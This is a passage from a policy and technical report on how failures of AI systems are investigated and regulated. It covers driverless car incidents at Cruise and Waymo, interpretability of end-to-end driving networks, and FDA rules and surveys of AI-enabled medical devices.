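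Exponent traced the dragging to the module that works out where on the car a collision has occurred. The module used the last tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before impact, only the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors it relied on, and her tracked position was wrong. The module therefore classified a frontal impact as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was designed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in the stored map, the software did not identify the car's position as a suitable place to stop.

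The software's label for the pedestrian had been unstable, as in Tempe, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the dragging because, after a collision, the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. Without separate records from the tracking, collision and mapping functions, an investigator could easily have blamed the unstable label.

The first impact is more disputed. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman (2024) challenges this in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* using Exponent's own data, which indicate that the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Almost five seconds before impact, the software had also predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between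 them, but it did not account for that possibility.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that the corrected version would have kept the car still. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had ceased operations. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, lists the cause only as "NR", and the detailed public diagnosis comes from the investigation Cruise paid for.

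### Waymo and stopped school buses

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The car passed the bus's extended stop arm and students who were getting off.

In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo blamed a software release from that August. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. Because the fault arose from the old feature and the new predictions together, tests of either one alone might have missed it.

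Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating a rise in these incidents. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, they installed a correction under which staying stopped for the bus takes priority over getting out of its way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

Another incident followed on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a message asking whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. This time the wrong information came from a person, although from the roadside the incident looked like the fault Waymo had corrected. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes a further case,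 from 25 March.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether the correction was adequate and to find the causes of the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026) and was still open in early December. So far, only the original fault has a detailed explanation, which comes from Waymo.

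NHTSA found that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it had identified happened after the software fix, but the fix may still have reduced their monthly rate. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA's first investigation continued for almost a year afterwards, so even a lower rate could have produced most of the incidents. NHTSA has not published the total. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

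### Networks that steer directly from camera images

Investigators of the Uber and Cruise crashes could examine what each part of the software passed to the next. An end-to-end driving network removes many or all of the divisions between parts. In 2016, Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia trained a network to turn images from a front-facing camera directly into steering commands by imitating human drivers. They did not program separate parts to find lanes or other cars. Tesla later announced that version 12 of its driver-assistance software had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with an end-to-end network.

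If a network like this had driven the SUV in Tempe, the log might have contained only the camera images, the speed, and the steering and braking commands. An investigator could tell from it that the SUV had not braked for Herzberg, but not whether the network had failed to detect her or had detected her and wrongly predicted her path.

The investigator could still replay the recording with changes, such as removing the bicycle, brightening the scene or moving Herzberg to a crosswalk. If the network braked only when the bicycle was gone, that would be strong evidence that the bicycle mattered, but it would not identify a rule that an engineer could rewrite. Engineers would usually train the network further, which could also change how it drives in other situations.

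Networks that imitate people can learn shortcuts too. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes a dashboard light that turns on when the driver brakes. In the training recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so a network can predict the driver's braking well by braking whenever the light is on. When the network drives by itself, it may not start braking for a pedestrian, because the light is off.

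One proposed substitute for separate modules is a network that also produces intermediate outputs. UniAD, presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), is trained as a whole but has parts that track objects, map the road, predict movements and plan a path. If developers log these outputs, an investigator could check whether the network had tracked a pedestrian.

However, the parts of UniAD pass each other long lists of numbers that contain more information than the readable outputs. The log might show a correctly tracked pedestrian even if the planning part had made little use of that information. In Uber's software, by contrast, the prediction stage applied a known rule to the recorded label, so the label did help determine the path it predicted. Developers could get closer to this by giving UniAD's planning part only the readable outputs, as in a concept bottleneck model,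 but it would lose any useful detail those outputs leave out. They could also delete the pedestrian from the network's internal activity and check whether the planned path changes.

Other developers train models to write a reason for each manoeuvre, such as "slowing because a pedestrian is crossing". These sentences are easy to search after a crash, but they have the same fidelity problem as the written reasoning of medical models, and the training data can make it worse. For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Jinkyu Kim and colleagues had people watch recorded drives and write down what the driver was doing and why. The annotators were not the drivers, so a model trained on their sentences learns to give reasons that an observer would find plausible.

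Some newer models write the reason before they choose a path, so the reason could influence the choice. Nvidia found it had to train its Alpamayo-R1 model (2025) specifically to make its actions agree with its reasons, and reported that this improved agreement by 37%. Agreement alone does not prove that the reasons influence the actions, and a stronger test is to replace a written reason such as "a pedestrian is crossing" with "the road is clear" and see whether the model still plans to brake. Until a model passes tests like this, an investigator should treat its written reasons as leads to check against the sensor data.

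### Rules on recording, reporting and safety cases

US federal rules are strongest on reporting. Under an NHTSA order first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes if an automated driving system was running at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. Since June 2025, they have had to report the most serious ones within five days. Unlike a medical device manufacturer, the company does not first decide whether its product may have contributed. These reports helped prompt the Cruise investigation. But the order covers only crashes, so Waymo does not have to report under it that a car passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

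Federal recording rules require much less detail than the NTSB had in Tempe. If a car has an event data recorder, it must store information such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash, but it doesn't have to store which objects the software detected. California also requires automated vehicles approved for public use to keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, which could be enough to attempt a replay.

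A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. US federal rules do not require companies to submit one before putting an automated vehicle on the road. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, a more modest document that was voluntary at the time.

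Many other countries approve vehicles under United Nations regulations. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a recorder that stores when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. The software version must also be identifiable. These records help establish whether the person or the system was driving, but they would not have included the changing labels in Tempe. In January 2026, an expert group agreed the draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving, which would also require a safety case, audits of the company's safety management, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in use.

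The European Union requires event data recorders in new cars and has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers of these vehicles must document how they control hazards, show that the system is free of unreasonable risk, record data about automated driving and report safety problems that occur in use. The EU's AI Act largely leaves vehicles to these approval rules instead of directly applying its own requirements for high-risk systems.

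None of these rules requires a driving model to be explainable. Authorities can ask for the system's design and the manufacturer's hazard analysis, but the manufacturer can support its case with simulations, track tests and road data, without explaining a network's individual outputs. The rules also do not generally require the kind of module logs that made the Tempe diagnosis possible.

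## Surveys of the devices that regulators have cleared

Regulators publish the names of products they have allowed onto the market, but they seldom publish an opinion on whether a particular heatmap or written explanation is good enough. In the United States, most authorisations come with a short public summary of the evidence. Research teams have read hundreds of these summaries to find out what the products show their users and how their makers tested them. The resulting counts are the best public measure of what regulators have accepted.

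### How many devices there are

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) gives the newest full count, 1,614 entries with decisions up to June 2026. The FDA authorised 18 of them in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries.

Each entry is an authorisation, so a product appears again when FDA authorises a new version. Aidoc, for example, has 35 entries but only six product names. Merging the repeats leaves about 1,195 devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines, in which the model typically performs a task such as removing noise from the image. Percentages of the whole list therefore cover many products that make no diagnosis and produce little that a doctor would need explained.

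The list is also incomplete. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency compiles it mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, so it can miss a product whose maker described it in other words.

Of the 1,614 authorisations, 1,553 used the 510(k) route, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants had already led to 181 later 510(k) clearances. The most reused was a 2018 grant for software that alerts stroke teams to a blocked artery in the brain. It created the triage category, and 85 more products or versions from 27 manufacturers have since followed it under the same product code.

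### What cleared products show their users

In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) examined 104 products that use deep learning to help interpret medical images. They used the public summaries of 140 clearances between January 2016 and October 2023, and consulted the makers' online documentation in the few cases where a summary was ambiguous.

Triage tools made up 59% of the products. Another 19% were detection tools, which mark suspicious regions while the clinician reads the scan. The rest gave a diagnostic score or category, combined detection with diagnosis, or, for one application only, interpreted the image without a clinician.

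McNamara and colleagues then recorded any output that could help a clinician understand the main result. The most common entry was "none", meaning that the product gave only an overall result for the image. Location marks, such as boxes and heatmaps, were the next most common. Five products described the finding in words, such as "round" for a lesion, five gave measurements, and one showed similar cases from its training data. No product offered a counterfactual explanation, although the technique was already popular in research.

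The survey's definition of an explanation is generous. It counts as localisation both the box that a detection tool draws around a spot on the lung and a heatmap added to a network that classifies whole images. The box is often the network's answer, not an account of how the network reached it. It is useful because a radiologist can look inside it and decide whether the spot is a tumour, but it does not show whether the network responded to the spot's shape, its brightness or a nearby rib. The heatmap raises the problems of fidelity that laboratory tests have found.

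McNamara and colleagues also excluded two broad product codes for image-processing software, which account for 466 entries in Alshahrani's count. Their survey is getting old too, since 751 of the 1,614 entries date from 2024 or later. Newer products may well explain more, particularly if they contain models that write text. FDA has said it will look for ways to tag devices built on such models, which would make them easier to survey.

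### Why triage software cannot mark the scan

All 14 products for bleeding in the brain were triage tools, so none of them marked the suspected bleed. The 14 products for breast cancer included triage, detection, diagnosis and combined tools, and some of them marked the image. This difference is not due to how neural networks work, because developers can produce a heatmap for a head CT as easily as for a mammogram.

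The restriction goes back to ContaCT, the stroke product behind the 2018 grant. Its maker, Viz.ai, applied in September 2017, and FDA put the new category into class II the following February. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) wrote the category's terms into the federal regulations. They rule out marks on the image and require that every case stay in the reading queue and that normal care continue alongside the device. The category's entry in FDA's *Product Classification* is stricter, describing software that provides no information from the image analysis other than triage and notification. Read literally, that rules out a heatmap, an estimate of the bleed's volume, or a sentence describing the bleed.

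FDA does not give a reason for the ban on marks in its order, but one of the risks it lists is that clinicians will use the alert to make the diagnosis. A box on the scan could encourage that, because the radiologist might take it as confirmation or look less carefully at the rest of the brain. Without a mark, the radiologist has to read the whole scan as usual. The ban is defensible, given how little heatmaps helped clinicians reject bad advice in experiments, but it makes the product harder to audit in use. With marks, a hospital might notice that repeated false alarms highlighted the same corner of the image and suspect a shortcut.

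Companies may also have commercial reasons to prefer triage. McNamara and colleagues explain that the main study needed to clear a triage tool tests the software by itself. Software that claims to help with detection and diagnosis belongs to another category, which covers "detection, localization, and characterization" of findings (Carey, *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*). The regulation for that category requires evidence that the product improves radiologists' performance, which involves recruiting them to read cases with and without it. A company with a network that can mark bleeds could therefore still choose to sell it as a triage tool without that feature.

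### LumineticsCore

McNamara and colleagues found only one application for software that works without a clinician, which was diabetic eye disease. FDA granted the De Novo request for the first such product, LumineticsCore (then called IDx-DR), in April 2018. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's retinas, and the software refers the patient to an eye specialist, advises another test in a year or reports that the pictures are not good enough. No specialist looks at the images before the result comes back.

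Its design is easier to interpret than that of most image networks. Separate detectors look for lesions that eye doctors know, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs into a result. This arrangement resembles a concept bottleneck. If the product misses a case, its engineers can check whether the bleeding detector failed to respond or the final step gave its response too little weight. They may not be able to tell why a detector failed, because the detectors rely partly on neural networks.

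FDA based its decision on a prospective trial at ten primary care sites. The company enrolled 900 people with diabetes, and an independent reading centre graded their eyes using more detailed images than the software received. The targets set before the trial were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Among the 819 people with usable results, the software detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87.4%) and correctly identified 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%).

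The lesion detectors mattered less. The rules that FDA attached to the new category require a full description of the software's technical parameters, including its algorithms, so reviewers would have learned how the product was built. But the rules do not require later products to use lesion detectors. The result sent to the clinic also does not show which lesions the software found, so by McNamara's definition the product gives no explanation. The rules also require clinical performance data, a training programme for users and tests of whether that training works. FDA has since cleared competing eye tests through the 510(k) route, and a competitor could meet all these requirements with a single opaque network.

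### Sepsis ImmunoScore

Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore received its De Novo grant in April 2024. It estimates the risk that a hospital patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or will develop it within 24 hours. Doctors use it for adults they suspect of having an infection. The model takes up to 22 inputs, including age, vital signs and blood tests, and returns a score and one of four risk categories. It also shows the clinician the inputs behind the score.

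Doctors cannot check a prediction of future sepsis by looking at the patient, so they need more from the display than they would from a mark on a scan. The display can expose a bad input, such as a mistyped temperature or a blood sample from the wrong patient, and can remind the doctor which measurements the model did not have. It may still not faithfully represent how the model used those inputs.

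The clinical evidence concerned the score, which had an AUC of 0.81 in the published validation on 698 patients from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. The company also reported a likelihood ratio for each category, the number by which a result multiplies a patient's odds of having sepsis. The ratios ran from about 0.1 in the lowest category to about 8 in the highest. In a group where 30% of patients have sepsis, the risk would be about 4% in the lowest category and 77% in the highest.

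The researchers calculated the scores from stored samples and records, and the treating doctors did not see them. The study could show that the categories separated patients by risk, but not that displaying the inputs helped anyone notice a wrong score. The pivotal evidence did not test an explanation in either product. FDA accepted a readable design in one and an informative screen in the other, and judged both mainly by how well their outputs matched the patients' actual conditions.

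Some hospital software has not been through even this much review, so it would not appear in any survey of cleared devices. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the records company Epic supplied to hospitals without FDA clearance. In an independent test, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite it as a widely used model that failed in practice.

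### Bias and demographics in the public summaries

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, checked for bias assessments in the summaries of all 691 devices on FDA's list up to July 2023. They counted a bias assessment whenever a summary gave separate results for any subgroup, whether or not the results were good. Sixty summaries (8.7%) met that standard. Of these, 49 gave results by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity and one by skin tone.

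Only 31 summaries (4.5%) described the participants' demographics. In 13 of those, fewer than a fifth of the participants belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. The median reported sample size was 300, which leaves few diseased patients in any one group.

Reporting has improved in some respects and deteriorated in others:

| Included in the public summary or found by searching | Cleared before 2021 (437 devices) | Cleared in 2021 or later (254 devices) |
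|---|---|---|
| Separate results for any subgroup | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Whether data collection was prospective or retrospective | 39.4% | 52.4% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| A related peer-reviewed publication | 43.7% | 31.9% |

The last row may partly reflect the longer time researchers have had to publish on the older devices. The rise in subgroup results is harder to dismiss, although four in five of the newer summaries still had none. Some of the products without assessments are ones such as scanners, for which an error rate for each group may not be a natural measure. A fairer survey would separate these from products that diagnose disease.

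In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, another team scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on whether they reported 17 characteristics of the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Devices authorised after the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021 scored only 0.88 points higher. More than half of the summaries gave no performance figures, and therefore none for separate groups.

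Public documentation is also sparse in Europe. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, published in 2024, graded 14 medical imaging products on their publicly available information, with scores ranging from 6.4% to 60.9%. The documents for all 14 specified the software's inputs and outputs. Half summarised the method, five said where the training data came from, and three explained how people had labelled it. An outsider would need those last two details to guess which shortcuts a network might have learned.

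### Clinical studies and patient outcomes

Regulators could reasonably accept an unexplained model if its validation were strong enough. In two surveys, just over half of the summaries mentioned clinical testing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices, or 55.9%. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 summaries and found clinical testing mentioned in 54%. GPT-4.1's answers on this item matched those of human readers about 81% of the time, so the 54% is approximate.

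Li and colleagues also found that the share of summaries describing a prospective study stayed at around 10% over time, while the share mentioning tests at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. Testing at more sites should expose more hospital-specific shortcuts. About 27% of the summaries mentioned testing clinicians together with the device. Only that kind of study could show whether an explanation helps its reader, and it would need to include some clinicians who used the device without the explanation.

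Evidence that patients end up healthier is much rarer. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for clinical trials linked to the 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices, posted results for 12 and trials with a patient-centred main outcome, such as death, stroke, readmission or quality of life, for three. For most of the 34 devices, the trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute. Nine reported any subgroup analysis, and three of those included race or ethnicity.

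The count of three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through registration numbers on FDA's summary pages, supplemented by an automated search of published papers, so they could have missed trials that began after clearance or used another name for the product. They acknowledge that they may have undercounted, and that without a comparison group they cannot tell whether other medical devices do any better. Some products, such as software that sharpens MRI scans, would also not be expected to have a mortality trial. Still, Lin and colleagues, who read the summaries, found patient outcomes in only three of 691 and randomised trials in six. Most of the public evidence is about whether a model's output is correct, and little of it covers how doctors respond to that output or what happens to patients afterwards.

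### What the reviewers saw

FDA states on its list page that the summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain. Li and colleagues put the average summary at 11 pages, whereas a full submission often runs to hundreds. A blank in a survey can therefore mean either that the maker did not do a test or that FDA reviewed test results that the public has not seen.

*Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that critics often confuse rigor with transparency, and treat a sparse summary as proof of weak validation. The regulation for triage devices supports this point. It requires results for important subsets of cases, with a summary in the labelling that goes to users. If makers have followed that rule, FDA has seen many more subgroup results than Lin and colleagues could find. But the rule's examples are subsets such as disease stage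 and scanner type. It does not mention race or sex, so makers could comply without making the comparisons most people have in mind when they ask about bias.

Outsiders cannot infer the missing evidence from the rules, because FDA deliberately allows different kinds of study. AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* covers work by Diab and Lotter, who describe a range from nonclinical to prospective validation and found that study designs vary with the product's use.

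Longer summaries would not necessarily solve the problem either. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) hypothesize that a summary can contain plenty of technical and procedural detail but little that helps readers judge fairness. This still needs testing, but JLK's summary for its bleed detector is a reasonable example. It is more detailed than most, yet it never splits the results by race and bleed size together.

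This problem affects the counts of explanation types less than the counts of bias assessments. A heatmap or a list of inputs is part of what the customer sees, so a maker has little reason to leave it out of the product's description. But the counts don't show whether makers tested their explanations. A company could have given FDA the results of a randomisation check on its heatmaps, or no evidence about them, and McNamara's survey would record the same location mark.

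Even these limited records depend on continued FDA review. Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to exempt some radiology software from the 510(k) requirement, including six of the ten product codes in McNamara's survey, as listed in FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025). A company with one suitable clearance could then have sold further products of these types without a new submission. Harrison.ai promised transparency measures in return, but researchers would have had no new 510(k) summaries to read for these products. FDA refused partly because of variable device performance, the risk of false results and the limits of postmarket monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. In the decision letter quoted by Carey, FDA also replied that one clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the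 processes that produced even that device.

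## What the US device regulator asks for

FDA's rules allow a product to give its users no reason for an output, and the agency has cleared many such products. Statutes and regulations bind manufacturers. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. Discussion papers carry even less weight, because FDA uses them to ask questions. Only one part of US device law, an exemption for some software that advises clinicians, gives weight to reasons a person can follow.

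### The exemption for decision-support software

Congress created the exemption in December 2016 as part of the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's current reading of it is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document. Software is not a medical device, and so needs no FDA review, if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
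2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient or carer.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

To make independent review possible, FDA recommends that the maker state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. The clinician should also see relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or corrupted inputs. The maker can describe the method by summarizing its general approach, and FDA gives "AI/ML techniques" as an example. A model can therefore still meet the condition even if nobody can interpret its weights.

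In a less clear-cut example from FDA, a program reads a patient's record, including the radiologist's report on a mammogram, and suggests options for follow-up. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and publishes a summary of its performance. FDA would still regulate the program as a device because the clinician cannot tell which parts of the record it considered, cannot check that the training and validation cases were independent, and does not learn which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

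FDA asks for key variables, which is close to asking for a feature attribution, but it does not specify how to identify them or ask for evidence that the model used them. It mentions usability testing, which can show that clinicians understand a display even if the display misrepresents how the model works. A maker could list the inputs with the largest Shapley values, but models that respond quite differently to the same change in a patient can produce the same list.

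Software that fails the condition can still reach the market as a device under FDA's ordinary rules. Makers therefore have an incentive to display reasons that satisfy the condition, because doing so avoids the review in which FDA might have checked those reasons and the accuracy of the advice. As a safeguard, the statute lets the government bring a type of software back under device regulation, after giving notice and taking comments, if that software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

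### Why image-reading software cannot use it

JLK's bleed detector could not qualify for the exemption however well it explained its alerts, because it analyses CT scans. FDA counts X-rays, ultrasound, pathology slides and pictures of skin as medical images, and even an ordinary photograph if software analyses it for a medical purpose. A radiologist's written report does not count as an image, so exempt software may use the sentence "a BIRADS category 4 lesion is present", which grades a suspicious finding on a mammogram, but may not analyse the mammogram. Similarly, it may use a single blood glucose result, which is medical information, but may not analyse the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which is a pattern.

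FDA illustrates the boundary with pairs of similar products:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours from the same inputs | Urgency |
| Drafts a report and a suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image to generate the findings | Use of an image |
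| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate action | Urgency and type of input |

The exclusion of images does not depend on how easily a clinician can check the software's answer. A radiologist can confirm a bleed by looking at the scan, but when software predicts a future heart attack, a clinician can check only the inputs. FDA does not discuss this difference, but points out that the statute leaves image-analysis software under device regulation, where it has been for many years.

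### The January 2026 revision and the Epic Sepsis Model

FDA published revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software outside device regulation could previously offer only a list of treatment recommendations. FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the revision as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without premarket review.

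Software that supports urgent decisions still does not qualify for the exemption. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA moved this restriction from the condition about recommendations to the condition about independent review, without changing its overall approach. FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that automation bias grows under time pressure. Covington objects that FDA still has not defined which decisions are "time critical".

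One of FDA's examples of a device is software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect sepsis and raises an alarm. Showing the clinician the reasons for the alarm would not exempt the software, because the decision is urgent. Hospitals nevertheless used the Epic Sepsis Model without FDA clearance. Many had adopted it before 2022, when FDA first issued final guidance on the exemption.

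Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in 2021, covering about 38,000 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had the condition.

The Epic model was a form of logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network, but it was proprietary, so trade secrecy hindered outsiders more than complexity did. Its main fault was that it gave no alert for most patients with sepsis. A doctor could not have learned this by checking the temperature and blood results behind a single alert. Wong and colleagues found it by comparing the model's scores with patients' outcomes.

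### The 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

For products that are devices, FDA gives its most detailed recommendations in a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025). FDA released the draft on 7 January 2025 and had not finished it by October 2026, when it made finishing it one of its top priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

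FDA acknowledges in the draft that many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may not match any plausible biological mechanism. It responds mainly by asking for more information about the model and its testing, including a description of the model and its training detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. This would give FDA's reviewers details that the maker might otherwise keep as trade secrets, but nobody would be able to interpret the equivalent network's weights either.

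FDA defines transparency as communicating relevant information about a device's performance and design so that people can understand and act on it. Users should learn that the device contains AI, what its output means, what data the maker used, how the device performs in important groups of patients and what its limitations are. The draft includes a sample model card for presenting these facts, though they may not be enough for a radiologist to understand why the device flagged a particular scan.

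FDA discusses heatmaps and similar displays briefly in an appendix. It accepts that they can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output, but warns that they can also "significantly mislead users" if the maker has not designed and validated them well. It recommends "appropriate testing" without specifying the tests. The scorecard that four FDA scientists proposed five months later could fill part of that gap. Greater confidence is a doubtful benefit by itself, since clinicians in several experiments became more confident without becoming clearly more accurate.

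In this passage, the regulator does not ask makers to include an explanation display. A company that leaves one out has no display to validate, so the recommendation could discourage explanations as well as improve them.

### Subgroups and test data

The draft is more specific about bias. FDA recommends reporting performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and the equipment that collected the data. If relevant demographic information is missing, the maker should explain why it is missing and how the maker has controlled the resulting risk. If the device has a serious weakness when used on one group, telling users about it may not be enough to make the device acceptable.

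These analyses may still be too small to detect a gap. Unless a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group, FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients in it and doesn't require enough to support a statistical conclusion. This approach can produce imprecise results like JLK's sensitivity figure for Black patients.

FDA also describes how shortcuts arise, for example when all the melanoma photographs in a dataset include a ruler. It recommends exposing such shortcuts with test data from sites that did not supply the training data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It warns that a confounder present in both the training and test data is particularly hard to find.

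FDA also recommends a worst-case calculation for software that rejects poor images before analysing them, in which every rejected image counts as an error. Suppose two phone apps use the same network to detect melanoma, and each receives the same 100 photographs of melanomas. App A rejects 20 and detects 72 of the remaining 80, a sensitivity of 90%. App B rejects five and detects 76 of the remaining 95, a sensitivity of 80%. App A's sensitivity may be higher because it rejected the difficult cases. In the worst-case calculation, app A's sensitivity is 72% and app B's is 76%.

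FDA notes that the main evidence for software that helps clinicians interpret images usually comes from reader studies, which compare clinicians' performance with and without the device. The draft does not ask for another group of clinicians who see the output without its explanation, so these studies would not show whether the explanation helps.

### Monitoring and planned changes

The FDA recommends that makers watch for changes in performance after sale, investigate the causes, correct the problem and tell users about it. But nearly all AI-enabled devices take the 510(k) route, where the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan unless the rules for that type of device require one. The FDA can require monitoring as a special control when it grants a De Novo request, or as a condition of approval for a class III device.

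The suggested plan would be more useful for detecting drift than for diagnosing an individual malfunction. FDA recommends tracking shifts in input data and faults such as missing values or duplicate records. The plan's listed components do not include the records an investigator would need to rerun a case in which the device missed a bleed. FDA does recommend recording which device version was used for each patient in a validation study, so manufacturers that follow the draft will already have part of the system needed to keep such records.

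A maker that finds a problem or collects better data may want to retrain its model. It can seek FDA's agreement to specified changes in advance by including a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. For example, the maker of a bleed detector might plan to retrain the network on more epidural bleeds and release the new version only if sensitivity does not fall in any group. A careful plan would also include repeating the subgroup audit and any tests of the explanation display on the retrained network. FDA authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had given it explicit authority to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

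### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, and its answers to the same question can vary. On 18 August 2026, FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. On its page for the paper, FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not propose any change of policy.

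The paper outlines a way to judge risk along two axes, as Lenz (2026) describes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The first is what the software does. It may give non-directive output, direct someone else's action, act under a clinician's supervision or act alone. For example, software for insulin treatment might summarise glucose readings, recommend a dose, adjust a pump while a nurse supervises or adjust the pump by itself. The second axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

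Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how the two axes relate to the existing device classes or how much evidence each level of risk would require. The framework also does not settle which generative tools are devices.

For premarket evaluation, FDA is considering an approach modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. It would begin with benchmarking, in which reusable tests measure the device's clinical knowledge, analytic ability and safety. Clinical confirmation would follow, and could involve running the device on past cases, having it talk to people acting as patients, or using it in a hospital without letting its answers affect care. Lenz considers this essentially verification and validation under new names, and wants FDA to deal first with how makers should set the device's requirements.

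One weakness of the comparison with doctors is that a network can pass a test by using shortcuts and then fail on a case that looks easy to a person. An examiner can reasonably assume that a medical student who answers a few hundred questions well has understood the subject. Asking for reasons is also less informative with a generative model than with a student, because the reasons the model gives may have had little to do with its answer.

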